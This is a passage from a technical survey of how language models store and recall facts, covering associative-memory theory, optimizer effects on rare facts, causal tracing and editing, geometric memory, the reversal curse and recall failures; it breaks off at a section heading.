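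A common fact can also temporarily erase a rare one. Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti (2024), in *Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent*, worked this out for two keys of length one with a dot product of $c$, frequencies $f_1$ and $f_2$, and a different answer for each. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the margins by which each right answer outscores the wrong one. Each step changes the first margin in proportion to

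$$\frac{f_1}{1+e^{m_1}}-\frac{c\,f_2}{1+e^{m_2}}$$

and the second margin by the same formula with the subscripts exchanged. Suppose the keys for Thailand and Laos have a dot product of 0.95 and Thailand makes up 75% of the examples. If both margins start at zero, the first step raises Thailand's in proportion to 0.51 and lowers that of Laos in proportion to 0.46. The memory now answers "Bangkok" for both countries. As Thailand's margin grows, its updates shrink and Laos catches up, so both answers are eventually right. With very small steps, Thailand's margin remains larger by about $\ln 3$, or 1.1, since it is three times as common.

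Recovery is certain here because the matrix has room for both facts. When there are more inputs than dimensions, the weights with the lowest training loss do not always make the fewest errors. Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti found cases with three inputs and two dimensions in which those weights recalled the most common association incorrectly.

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, affects how quickly a model learns rare facts. Muon, which developers now use to train many large language models, rescales each gradient matrix so that its independent directions have about equal strength. *Optimizing Large Language Models with Chained LMOs* (2026) explains how this affects rare facts when keys and values are orthogonal. The gradient is a sum of outer products weighted by frequency, and the rescaling removes the frequency weighting, so common and rare facts enter the matrix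 equally strongly. The same paper cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which Muon's advantage over Adam, the standard optimizer, came mainly from the MLP layers and the value and output matrices of attention. Researchers think these parts act as associative memories.

*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) also assumes orthogonal embeddings, which limits a matrix to $d$ associations. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and shows that, on a very large batch, one step of gradient descent stores about the $d^{1/(2a)}$ most common facts, while one step of Muon stores about $d^{1+1/(2a)}$. With $a=1.5$ and $d=4096$, that would be 16 facts against 65,536, though these figures leave out logarithmic factors that are large at this size. In a simplified model of further training, gradient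 descent takes four steps to match Muon's first. Both optimizers eventually approach a capacity of about $d^2$, so Muon's advantage is mainly that it stores rare facts earlier. This advantage also depends on large batches, because Muon's rescaling cannot strengthen a fact that is missing from the batch.

Some parts of facts can be more common than others even when all facts are equally common. In *Muon Learns Facts Better*, Li, Di and colleagues (2026) trained a simplified attention layer on facts that combine one of 64 subjects with one of 16 relations, so each relation appears four times as often as each subject. Gradient descent took about twice as long to learn what depends on the subject as what depends on the relation, while Muon learned both at about the same time. For part of its training, a model trained with gradient descent can therefore identify that the answer is a capital, but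 not which capital.

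## Whether language models store facts as associations

Inspecting a trained model's weights or interfering with the model while it recalls a fact gives more direct evidence of how it stores facts than measuring its capacity, which alone cannot settle the question.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the output of an MLP layer as a sum over its $m$ hidden units:

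$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} f(x^\top k_i)\,v_i$$

Here $k_i$ comes from the layer's first matrix and $v_i$ from its second, and $f$ sets negative numbers to zero. Each hidden unit then acts as a memory cell. Its key $k_i$ determines which inputs activate it, and its value $v_i$ is what it adds to the residual stream.

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 cells per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen cells, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every cell, and 3.6 on average. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly superficial, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". More of the patterns in the upper layers concerned meaning, such as passages about TV shows.

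They then checked whether a cell's value predicts the word that follows its pattern. In up to 3.5% of cells in the upper layers, the token that best matched the value was the word that actually came next in the cell's strongest example, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. In the lower ten layers, the two almost never matched.

In these results, a layer usually combines many cells to make a prediction, rather than looking up one fact in one row of a table. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's cells, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual cell. Individual cells are still fairly easy to interpret. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds them almost as easy to interpret as the features produced by *sparse autoencoders*, which are separate networks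 that researchers train to split a model's activations into readable parts.

If each cell held one item, this model could hold 65,536 items. But one can also treat the activations of all the cells in a layer as a single key, and the second matrix as a linear associative memory. Such a memory can hold many more facts than it has cells, according to the capacity theorems.

### Tracing a fact through the model

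Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) took this second view in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They developed *causal tracing* to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls a fact. The method runs the same prompt three times.

1. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the researchers save all its internal vectors.
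2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the token vectors for "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less probable.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one of the saved vectors. The resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle" is the *indirect effect* of that vector.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

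Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model receive a vector that identifies the subject and add the subject's properties to it. In their account, attention in later layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact equally well.

In the Space Needle prompt, the model processes the name before it reaches the words that ask for a location. A lookup at the name therefore has to return many properties at once. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, tested for this in GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts per model. They took the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to the vector at the subject's last token. In the later layers, nearly half of these tokens appeared in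 Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Cancelling the early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL reduced the share of matching tokens by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%.

The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in this vector, before attention made it prominent. In 68.2% of GPT-2 XL's prompts, the attention output at the final position ranked the answer first in at least one layer. In about 30% of these cases, the weights of a single attention head already linked the subject's tokens to the answer. Attention therefore seems to store some associations itself, as well as moving information that the MLP layers have retrieved.

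In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments on 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Early MLP layers were important in the GPT models and most LLaMA models. In Qwen models, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect, and Choe and colleagues conclude that these models recall facts more through attention than through MLP layers.

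Choe and colleagues' own tests gave conflicting results on whether MLP or attention layers matter more for recall. In one, they restored a clean vector but kept one layer's output corrupted. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, keeping the most influential MLP layer corrupted removed 84% of the benefit of restoration, compared with 8% for the most influential attention layer. In another test, setting the outputs of several early attention layers to zero did substantial damage. Choe and colleagues trust the second test more because information can bypass a single attention layer. But early attention also combines the pieces of a name, such as "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea" for the sprinter Pietro Mennea. Zeroing those layers could therefore damage the key rather than remove the stored fact.

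### Locating a fact and changing it

Meng and colleagues supported their hypothesis by writing a new key-value pair into one MLP matrix, after which the model stated the new fact. However, this procedure doesn't depend on how the model stored the old fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies the method to a language model without attention, starts from the observation that any linear transformation can be considered an associative memory.

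*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits work best in the layers where causal tracing locates a fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. At layer 6, the usual layer for edits in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was $-0.13$, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

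Nearly all edits at layer 6 succeeded, which left little variation to explain. But the result was similar for other measures of success, such as whether an edit carried over to paraphrases. It also held when Hase and colleagues erased or strengthened a fact instead of replacing it.

One possible explanation is that an edit in one layer can outweigh what several others add to the residual stream. An edit that makes a model name Yangon as Myanmar's capital therefore does not show that the edited layer previously supplied "Naypyidaw". Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Their findings weaken the case that each fact is stored in a single location but are compatible with associations spread over several layers.

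In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues proposed a much more precise location for individual facts, in groups of two to five MLP neurons that they called *knowledge neurons*. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search method to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Suppressing such neurons shifted the model's probabilities but had little effect on which word it chose. The method therefore seems to find neurons that respond to regularities in text, whether or not these are facts.

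Niu and colleagues also tested edits to MLP weights. If an edit makes a model name Rome as Canada's capital, the model should also name Canada as the country whose capital is Rome. An edit that changes its output about "toothache" should also change its output about "tooth pain". The edits failed these tests, and Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

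This is a weaker objection to associative memory than to knowledge neurons. A hetero-associative memory would be expected to fail both tests, because it works in one direction only and a synonym can produce a different key. (Models show a similar one-sidedness with facts learned in ordinary training, which researchers call the reversal curse.)

### Facts spread over many components

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind tried to explain, at the level of individual neurons, how a language model looks up which sport an athlete plays. They extracted five of a pretrained model's MLP layers, which matched athletes to their sports with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of names. They ruled out some simple hypotheses about how these layers worked, but judged that they had mostly failed to reverse-engineer them.

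There may be little to find with such an analysis. In a pure lookup, one athlete's sport gives no information about another's, so the neurons need not follow a general rule. A distributed associative memory would also be hard to read neuron by neuron. The failure is consistent with that kind of storage, but equally consistent with other complicated mechanisms.

In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) had more success with the later stages of recall. They measured how much each attention head and MLP layer in Pythia-2.8b directly raised or lowered the scores of possible answers. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads read the subject and promote its properties, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Other heads read the relation and promote many countries, including Italy and Spain. A third group does both, and MLP layers also promote answers of the requested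 type.

Together, these contributions can produce the right answer even if none does so alone. Suppose the subject heads add 3 to the score of "Rome" and 2 to that of "Italy", while the relation heads add 2.5 to "Spain" and 2 to "Italy". Neither group ranks "Italy" first, but its total of 4 is the highest. Subject heads can also promote irrelevant properties. For example, one subject head promotes "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

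The evidence comes mainly from one model and a small set of handwritten prompts, but it fits a linear memory well. In a linear memory, a key that is the sum of a subject vector and a relation vector returns the sum of what each would return separately. But addition alone cannot distinguish two properties of the same type, such as the cities where a person was born and died, so the model also needs a way to select the property the prompt is about.

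### Geometric memory

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026; first released October 2025) offers the strongest alternative to the lookup account. It represents facts as a graph of entities, with edges between those that appear together in training.

In their terms, a model has memorised the graph *associatively* if, given a node $u$, it assigns high scores only to the nodes directly joined to $u$. In the simplest case, the score of $v$ is

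$$\Phi(u)^\top W\,\Phi(v),\qquad W\approx\sum_{(a,b)\in E}\Phi(a)\Phi(b)^\top$$

where $E$ is the set of edges. The embeddings $\Phi$ are arbitrary, nearly orthogonal vectors, so all the information about the graph is in $W$. This is a linear associative memory.

A model has memorised the graph *geometrically* if its scores reflect how close two nodes are in the whole graph, even when those nodes never appeared together. In the simplest case, the score for nodes $u$ and $v$ is $\Phi(u)^\top\Phi(v)$, and the information is in the arrangement of the embeddings.

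Suppose a model learns which stations are adjacent on a railway line A–B–C–D. In an associative memory with orthogonal embeddings, A and C score 0, just like two stations on unrelated lines. A geometric memory could place the four stations on a circle of radius one at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°. Adjacent stations then score 0.87, stations two stops apart score 0.5, and A and D score 0. This memory represents A and C as related even though no training example mentioned them together.

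Noroozizadeh and colleagues used the *path-star task* to find out which kind of memory a model has. In a path-star graph, many separate paths of the same length $\ell$ lead outward from a central node. The model learns every edge from separate examples. It also trains on some of the paths, where it is given the outermost node and has to write the route to it from the centre. It is then tested on paths that it has never seen as a whole.

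The hardest part is choosing the first node after the centre. With a lookup table, the model has to start at the outermost node and work back one node at a time until it reaches the right branch, all internally, before it writes its choice. In the strictest version, the researchers trained the model only on this first choice, so it got no feedback on the steps in between.

Learning such a chain of lookups should take time exponential in $\ell$, because the number of possible chains grows exponentially and all the wrong ones produce equally bad predictions, leaving gradient descent with no signal toward the right one. This is an intuition supported by related results rather than a proof for this task. Models failed when the researchers fixed the embeddings at random values, as the theory would suggest.

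Transformers with trainable embeddings, trained on 75% of the paths in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, chose the correct first node on unseen paths with up to 100% accuracy. Some paths were ten steps long. Training had made the embeddings of a path's first and outermost nodes more similar to each other than to those of other paths. The model could therefore compare the outermost node with each node next to the centre and pick the closest, which takes one step instead of $\ell$.

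It is unclear why the models learned this arrangement, because the obvious explanations fail:

- Practice on whole paths is unnecessary. A similar geometry appears in models that train only on separate edges.
- The models have enough weights to store these graphs as lookup tables. On small graphs, the same architectures do so if their embeddings are fixed.
- Lookup is easier to learn. On small graphs, an associative memory formed after two steps of gradient descent, while the geometry took about 100.
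- Geometry is not much more compact. For sparse graphs such as these, a lookup table needs at most about twice as much information.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues partly explained this geometry by studying a simpler network with no layer in which to store a lookup table. Its embeddings come to follow the main eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph, and these eigenvectors encode the graph's large-scale structure. This explains why the geometry arises when a network can't store a lookup table, but not why a deeper model learns the geometry when it could do either. The geometry is also less orderly in transformers than in the simpler network, which suggests that transformers mix the two kinds of storage.

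The experiments use symbolic graphs rather than natural language. Noroozizadeh and colleagues accept that lookup adequately accounts for disjoint facts, and say that geometry seems necessary only when facts depend on each other. Theorists also still use the lookup model. For example, *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) assumes an MLP that stores facts associatively and studies how attention learns to query it.

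### Putting the facts in the embeddings

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2026) shows how a geometric memory could store even unrelated facts. In its construction, there are $N$ subjects with $R$ relations each, such as capital, language and currency. Each subject's embedding consists of $R$ blocks, and each block encodes the answer for one relation. The embedding for Myanmar would have one block for Naypyidaw, another for Burmese and another for the kyat. If the prompt is about the capital, the MLP lets only the first block through.

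Encoding one of $N$ answers takes on the order of $\log N$ dimensions, so the embedding dimension and MLP width need only be of order $R\log N$. With random embeddings, the attention or MLP weights must instead grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts, $NR$. The construction saves more computation than storage, because the total number of parameters is similar but most are in the embedding table, where the model reads only the rows for the tokens in its prompt.

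This saving does not apply to questions that combine several facts, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?". To answer a question with $k$ links in one pass, the model needs either an MLP that stores all the facts or, in this construction, an embedding dimension that grows as $R^k$. If it writes down each intermediate answer, it can look up that person's embedding next and no longer needs most of the extra capacity.

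Models also learned this kind of solution by gradient descent. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, a one-layer transformer needed 128 dimensions to memorise every fact, compared with 512 when its embeddings were random and fixed. The facts contain about 690,000 bits, and the 128-dimensional embeddings of the 4,096 subjects contain about 524,000 numbers. If these embeddings held all the facts, they would store about 1.3 bits per number, which is within the range of measured capacities.

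Ravfogel and colleagues then froze the MLP and replaced the facts with new random ones, changing only the subject embeddings to encode the new answers. The model gave many of the new answers without retraining. In this model, the MLP works mainly as a selector and does not store the facts.

The evidence from pretrained language models is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues found that a linear function could predict many of a subject's properties from its internal vector in five of these models. The predictions were best about 50% to 80% of the way through the model and worse on the input embeddings. A lookup in earlier MLP layers would produce the same pattern by adding properties to the vector, as in the 2023 experiments by Geva and colleagues. Most names also consist of several tokens, so no single row of the embedding table can hold all the facts about them.

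### Where the two accounts differ

The two accounts predict different capacities for related facts. Suppose a model learns which town is farther north in every pair drawn from 1,000 towns. A lookup table has to store 499,500 facts, whereas a geometric memory needs only one latitude per town. Random facts have no such structure. Most capacity measurements use random data, so they provide little evidence about which kind of memory a model has, and they may underestimate how many related facts it can learn.

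When Ravfogel and colleagues gave their model too few dimensions to store all its facts, 78% to 84% of its errors were properties of the right subject but for the wrong relation, such as a language instead of a capital. Chance would give 0.37%. With fixed random embeddings and similar accuracy, the share was 39%. The difference is one of degree, because a lookup memory also confuses facts whose keys overlap. A more distinctive prediction of geometric memory is that a model will associate entities with close embeddings even if they never appeared together in training.

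If a model stores facts in a linear memory, editing one fact should disturb others in proportion to the overlap between their keys. If the keys are nearly orthogonal, the damage should be small, but the edit will also fail to update facts that follow from the new one. In a geometric memory, one embedding takes part in many relations, so moving it changes several answers. Some of these changes may follow correctly from the edit, and others may be damage, such as the distorted geometry that *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) describes in small models.

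## Facts that are stored but not recalled

A language model that cannot name Myanmar's capital may never have stored it, or may have stored it but fail to retrieve it (a *retrieval failure*), and the wrong answer alone doesn't show which happened. In a linear associative memory, no key will return the answer if the matrix has no outer product linking Myanmar to Naypyidaw. When the matrix does have one, a question retrieves the answer only if the key that the model computes from the question is close enough to the stored key.

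### How often recall fails

Calderon and colleagues applied their tests of encoding and recall to WikiProfile, a benchmark they built from 2,150 Wikipedia facts. Each fact has ten questions, including multiple-choice versions of the four recall questions. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of another band. The direct questions ask for the bassist, and the reverse questions ask for the band.

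They put these questions to 13 models, with and without *thinking*, meaning reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and graded over four million responses. These are the results for six of the models, as percentages of all facts:

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
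| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode nearly all the facts, but without thinking they fail to recall 26% and 34% of them, respectively. Part of this shortfall arises because a fact counts as recalled only if the model passes all four recall questions. In the larger models, 40% to 50% of the unrecalled facts failed only on the reverse questions, so the model could still state them in the forward direction.

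Recall improved with size between the smallest and largest Gemma models, with direct recall rising from 6% to 47% of encoded facts. Calderon and colleagues nevertheless conclude that making a model larger increases what it stores but does not necessarily improve recall. The share of all facts that were encoded but not recalled did rise, from 13% to 32%, but the largest model also encoded five times as many facts.

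Recall failed mostly on rare facts and reverse questions. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least visited. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Rewording a question without reversing it had no significant effect in any of 104 comparisons.

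In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but not recalled directly, and at most 20% of the facts that had failed the encoding test. Thinking also made these models' correct answers more consistent, so Calderon and colleagues rejected the explanation that it merely produces more varied answers, one of which is right by luck. In the Gemma models, which had no such training, a prompt to reason step by step made correct answers less consistent. Most of the facts need no deduction, though a model might deduce some from others that it can recall. The written reasoning may also supply better cues. For example, a model that first lists what it can recall about Scottish bands of the 1980s gives itself something like the passage in the encoding test.

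Because the encoding test uses only outputs, it can miss a fact that the weights hold or count a lucky guess as encoded. It also checks each fact only in the direction of the text, so a fact counts as encoded even if nothing in the weights leads from the bassist back to the band. Wikipedia is probably better represented in training data than most sources, so models may encode a smaller share of other facts. The figures also may not hold for the newer models that OpenAI and Google have since released.

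### The reversal curse

Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse in 2023. They trained models on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". When given a description, such as "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

This result helps to distinguish between theories of memory. A Hopfield network could store the name and the description as one pattern and complete it from either half. A linear memory that maps names $a_i$ to descriptions $b_i$ works in one direction only:

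$$W=\sum_i b_i a_i^\top,\qquad W a_j\approx b_j,\qquad W b_j=\sum_i b_i\,(a_i^\top b_j)\approx 0$$

The approximations hold if the vectors have length one and are nearly orthogonal. The matrix $W$ still contains the information for the reverse answer, because $W^\top b_j\approx a_j$, but a transformer never multiplies by $W^\top$. The simplest geometric memory gives the same score in both directions, so the reversal curse is also evidence against it.

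The training method could instead explain the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that predicting the next token in "A is B" reinforces only the prediction of B from A. A model could therefore show the curse whatever kind of memory it has, because it was never trained to predict A from B.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested what changes when training does cover both directions in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They hid words in the training sentences and had models fill them in, so the models sometimes had to predict the name from the description. On the fictional celebrities, reverse accuracy rose from near zero to 86% for a BERT model and 45% for Gemma 3 4B. When they hid other words but never the name, reverse accuracy was 0%.

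They then compared the MLP activations for a fact and its reverse in the successful models and found that they remained far apart. A linear classifier also could not reliably tell the change in activations between a fact and its reverse from the change between that fact and certain others. This suggests that training had added a second entry for the reverse direction, as a one-way memory would require. However, the distances come from only 20 facts, and the classifier would miss a non-linear link between the two entries.

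In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences with no new information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", to the training data. The model could then give reverse answers it had not been trained on. Their proof covers a one-layer transformer, where gradient descent favours weights with a small *nuclear norm* (the sum of a matrix's singular values).

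A single couple is enough to illustrate the idea. Let the columns of a matrix stand for the cues Alice and Bob, and the rows for the answers Alice and Bob. The fact that Alice's husband is Bob puts a 1 in the lower left, and $x$ is the strength of the reverse answer. Without and with the extra sentences, the matrices and their nuclear norms are

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&x\\1&0\end{pmatrix}:\; 1+|x|\qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&x\\1&1\end{pmatrix}:\; \sqrt{4+(1-x)^2}\quad(x\le 1)$$

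The norm on the left is smallest at $x=0$, so the memory has no reverse answer, while the norm on the right is smallest at $x=1$, where the reverse answer is as strong as the forward one. At $x=1$ the matrix is all ones, which is what Hebb's rule, with the diagonal included, would store for a single pattern containing both names. The extra sentences in effect turn a hetero-associative memory into an auto-associative one. The full proof also assumes that the vector for "wife" is the exact opposite of the vector for "husband". In practice, a pretrained model with a billion parameters reached about 50% on reverse questions when trained with the extra sentences, compared with almost zero without them.

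### Recognizing an answer that the model cannot produce

In the multiple-choice version of WikiProfile, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues infer that models store the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse.

A one-way memory would also produce good performance on multiple choice, so such performance is not evidence of a reverse entry. If the options are four bands, each band's name can serve as a forward key. The model can retrieve what it stores about each band and check whether Bobby Paterson appears. This fits the evidence that MLP layers add a subject's properties at the position of its name.

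Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, provide a harder test of the one-way account. They trained six models on fictional celebrities, some described with the name first and others with the description first. These are the ranges of accuracy across the models, where random choice among the options would give 25%:

| Order in training | Question gives | Free answer | Multiple choice |
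|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name first | Description | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | Name | 5–11% | 24–28% |
| Description first | Description | 85–94% | 22–31% |

A one-way memory explains all the free answers and the multiple-choice results for facts learned name first. But a model with such a memory should also have answered the other multiple-choice questions correctly. In the last row, the question contains the forward key, and the models produced the right name 85% to 94% of the time without options, but did no better than guessing when given options.

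Lin and colleagues attribute this to a bias in how models begin a lookup. When they prompted models to write down a relevant fact before choosing an answer, the models began with a name in 70% to 100% of cases. One model had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" was Uriah Hawthorne. Given four names to choose from, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose him. Training for 20 passes through the data instead of three did not help. The memory equations describe what a given key returns, but this failure seems to come from which key the model uses, so the one-way account needs an extra assumption to explain it.

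### Context that changes the answer

A model can also fail to recall a stored fact because of other text in the prompt. *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) calls this *context hijacking*. GPT-2 correctly places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, but answers "Chicago" if the prompt first states that the tower is not in Chicago. Jiang and colleagues tested the effect on a dataset of about 22,000 facts by adding an instruction not to think of a particular wrong answer. This made the wrong answer more probable than the right one in many more cases, and repeating the instruction increased the effect.

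To explain this, they devised a task called *latent concept association*. Each token stands for a list of $m$ yes-or-no concepts, and the model has to identify a hidden token from a context made up of similar tokens. In their solution, a one-layer transformer attends equally to every token in the context, and its value matrix is the memory:

$$W_V=\sum_t e_t\Big(\sum_{t'\in N_1(t)} e_{t'}\Big)^{\!\top}$$

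Here $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, and $N_1(t)$ is the set of its neighbours, the tokens that differ from $t$ in exactly one concept. If the embeddings are orthogonal, each answer's score is the share of context tokens that are its neighbours. With three concepts, the context 001, 010, 100 gives the answer 000. Adding 011, 101 and two copies of 110 changes the answer to 111, which now has four neighbours in the context, while 000 has three. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the learned matrix in trained one-layer models with this one, accuracy did not fall much.

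This memory adds up cues regardless of words like "not", which fits the effect of repetition. But in this construction a token is not its own neighbour, so the word "Chicago" in a prompt supports answers related to Chicago, not "Chicago" itself. The model therefore doesn't account for the main demonstrations, in which the prompt contains the wrong answer.

*Contextual entrainment* is a simpler explanation for those cases. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that language models give a higher probability to any token that has appeared in the prompt. If "Bananas are yellow" comes before a question about where Greece is, "yellow" becomes more probable, and even a single random word has this effect. According to *ENTRAP-VL* (2026), the same research traced the effect to particular attention heads, and switching them off weakened it. These heads can make a wrong answer more probable without involving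 the memory for facts.

Entrainment does not explain every case. Jiang and colleagues could also induce the wrong answer "French" with the word "France", which suggests that associations play some part. *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) found that a single irrelevant example made 11.5% of a Llama model's correct answers wrong and corrected 7.4% of its wrong ones. When the context contained no word of the type the question asked for, the model combined that type with features suggested by the context or the question, which is similar to what a memory that adds up cues would do.

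### Several facts about one subject

In psychology, the *fan effect* is the finding that the more facts people have learned about a person or place, the longer they take to recognize any one of them. A linear memory should have a similar weakness. Suppose each key is the sum of a subject vector and a relation vector, scaled to length one, with all these vectors orthogonal. Two facts about the same subject then have keys with a dot product of ½, so a question about one fact gives its answer a score of 1 and the answers to the subject's other facts a score of ½. If a softmax multiplies the scores by 4 and no other answers compete, the right answer still ranks first, but its probability falls from 88% when the subject has two facts to 45% when it has ten.

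Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, tested for the fan effect when models recall facts from the prompt. Their prompts listed 26 pairings of people and places, such as a nurse in a studio, and asked whether a given pairing was on the list. When the pairing was absent, two models, Mistral and SOLAR, were less sure of the correct answer if the person appeared in many other pairings. The effect was not significant for pairings that were on the list. An attention head could behave this way, because an exact match takes most of the attention weight, and partial matches matter more when there is no exact match.

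The evidence for a fan effect is thin. For places, SOLAR showed the opposite effect, and Roberts and colleagues say the effects may be too weak to cause errors. Their experiments also do not test recall from the weights. In WikiProfile, models recalled facts from popular pages better, although popular subjects presumably have more facts. Those facts also appear more often in training, which could hide a fan effect. To separate the two influences, researchers would have to vary the number of facts per subject while keeping the number of repetitions constant.

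### Sorting errors by rewording the question

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues propose sorting wrong answers by whether the model can recall the fact. They reword the question without adding hints, and vary the instructions and sampling settings. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original error a *semantic illusion*. If none does and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call it a *confabulation*. This definition is narrower than usual, but it still covers both facts that are missing from the weights and stored facts that none of the versions retrieved.

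In tests with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, 62% of errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. When the instructions also allowed "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4%, mostly because the models expressed uncertainty instead. The type of error also helps predict how easy it is to fix. Seven methods that use uncertainty to detect errors corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 4% of the confabulations.

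These results don't necessarily contradict WikiProfile, where rewording made no significant difference, because accuracy can stay the same overall while different wordings succeed on different questions. Kim and colleagues also accept a single success as proof of access, whereas Calderon and colleagues require a majority of correct answers. For the typical semantic illusion, only 13% to 17% of the rewordings worked. With ten independent attempts and a 13% chance of success each time, a model has a 75% chance of being right at least once. Some cases counted as semantic illusions may therefore be lucky guesses. Kim and colleagues checked that the rewordings did not make the right answer more likely on average, but this only rules out the possibility that the rewordings gave hints.

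### Why rare facts need better cues

Recall depends on the cue, and a linear memory model gives a rule for how the cue and the strength of a fact combine. As in the capacity calculations, an imperfect key multiplies the right answer's score by its cosine $c$ with the stored key. If training stored the fact with strength $g$, the score is about $cg$, which has to exceed the best wrong answer's score for the model to recall the fact.

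Suppose the memory recalls a fact only if its score, the fact's strength times the cosine, is at least 0.5. Training has stored a common fact with a strength of 1 and a rare one with a strength of 0.6. A full passage from the original text gives a cosine close to 1, so the memory recalls both facts. A short question with a cosine of 0.7 gives scores of 0.7 and 0.42, so the memory recalls only the common fact. This matches the pattern in WikiProfile, where popular and rare facts differed by 5 percentage points in encoding and 21 in recall. It also fits the larger benefit of thinking for rare facts, which for Gemini 3 Pro was 20 points, compared with 11 for popular facts.

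The explanation depends on cosines that these experiments did not measure. Two wordings of a question should have somewhat different cosines, yet wording made no measurable difference in WikiProfile, possibly because earlier layers convert different wordings into nearly the same key. Researchers could test this in an open-weight model by comparing the keys from the passage and from each question, and checking whether recall fails when $cg$ is small.

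## Confabulation as a spurious attractor

A Hopfield network that settles in a spurious attractor returns a definite, stable answer that nobody stored. A language model that confabulates also gives a definite answer with no stored fact behind it, and some researchers explain the second failure by the first. Their explanation works only if four things are true of language models:

1. Generating an answer repeats an update that has stable states.
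2. Stored facts are among those states.
3. Interference between stored facts creates further stable states.
4. Confident false answers come from ending up in one of those further states.

Interference alone isn't enough to make a confabulation a spurious attractor, because a linear memory also suffers from interference and has no stable states. The attractor explanation makes distinct predictions because it requires the error to be a stable state. For example, the error should survive small changes to the question.

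### What a language model repeats

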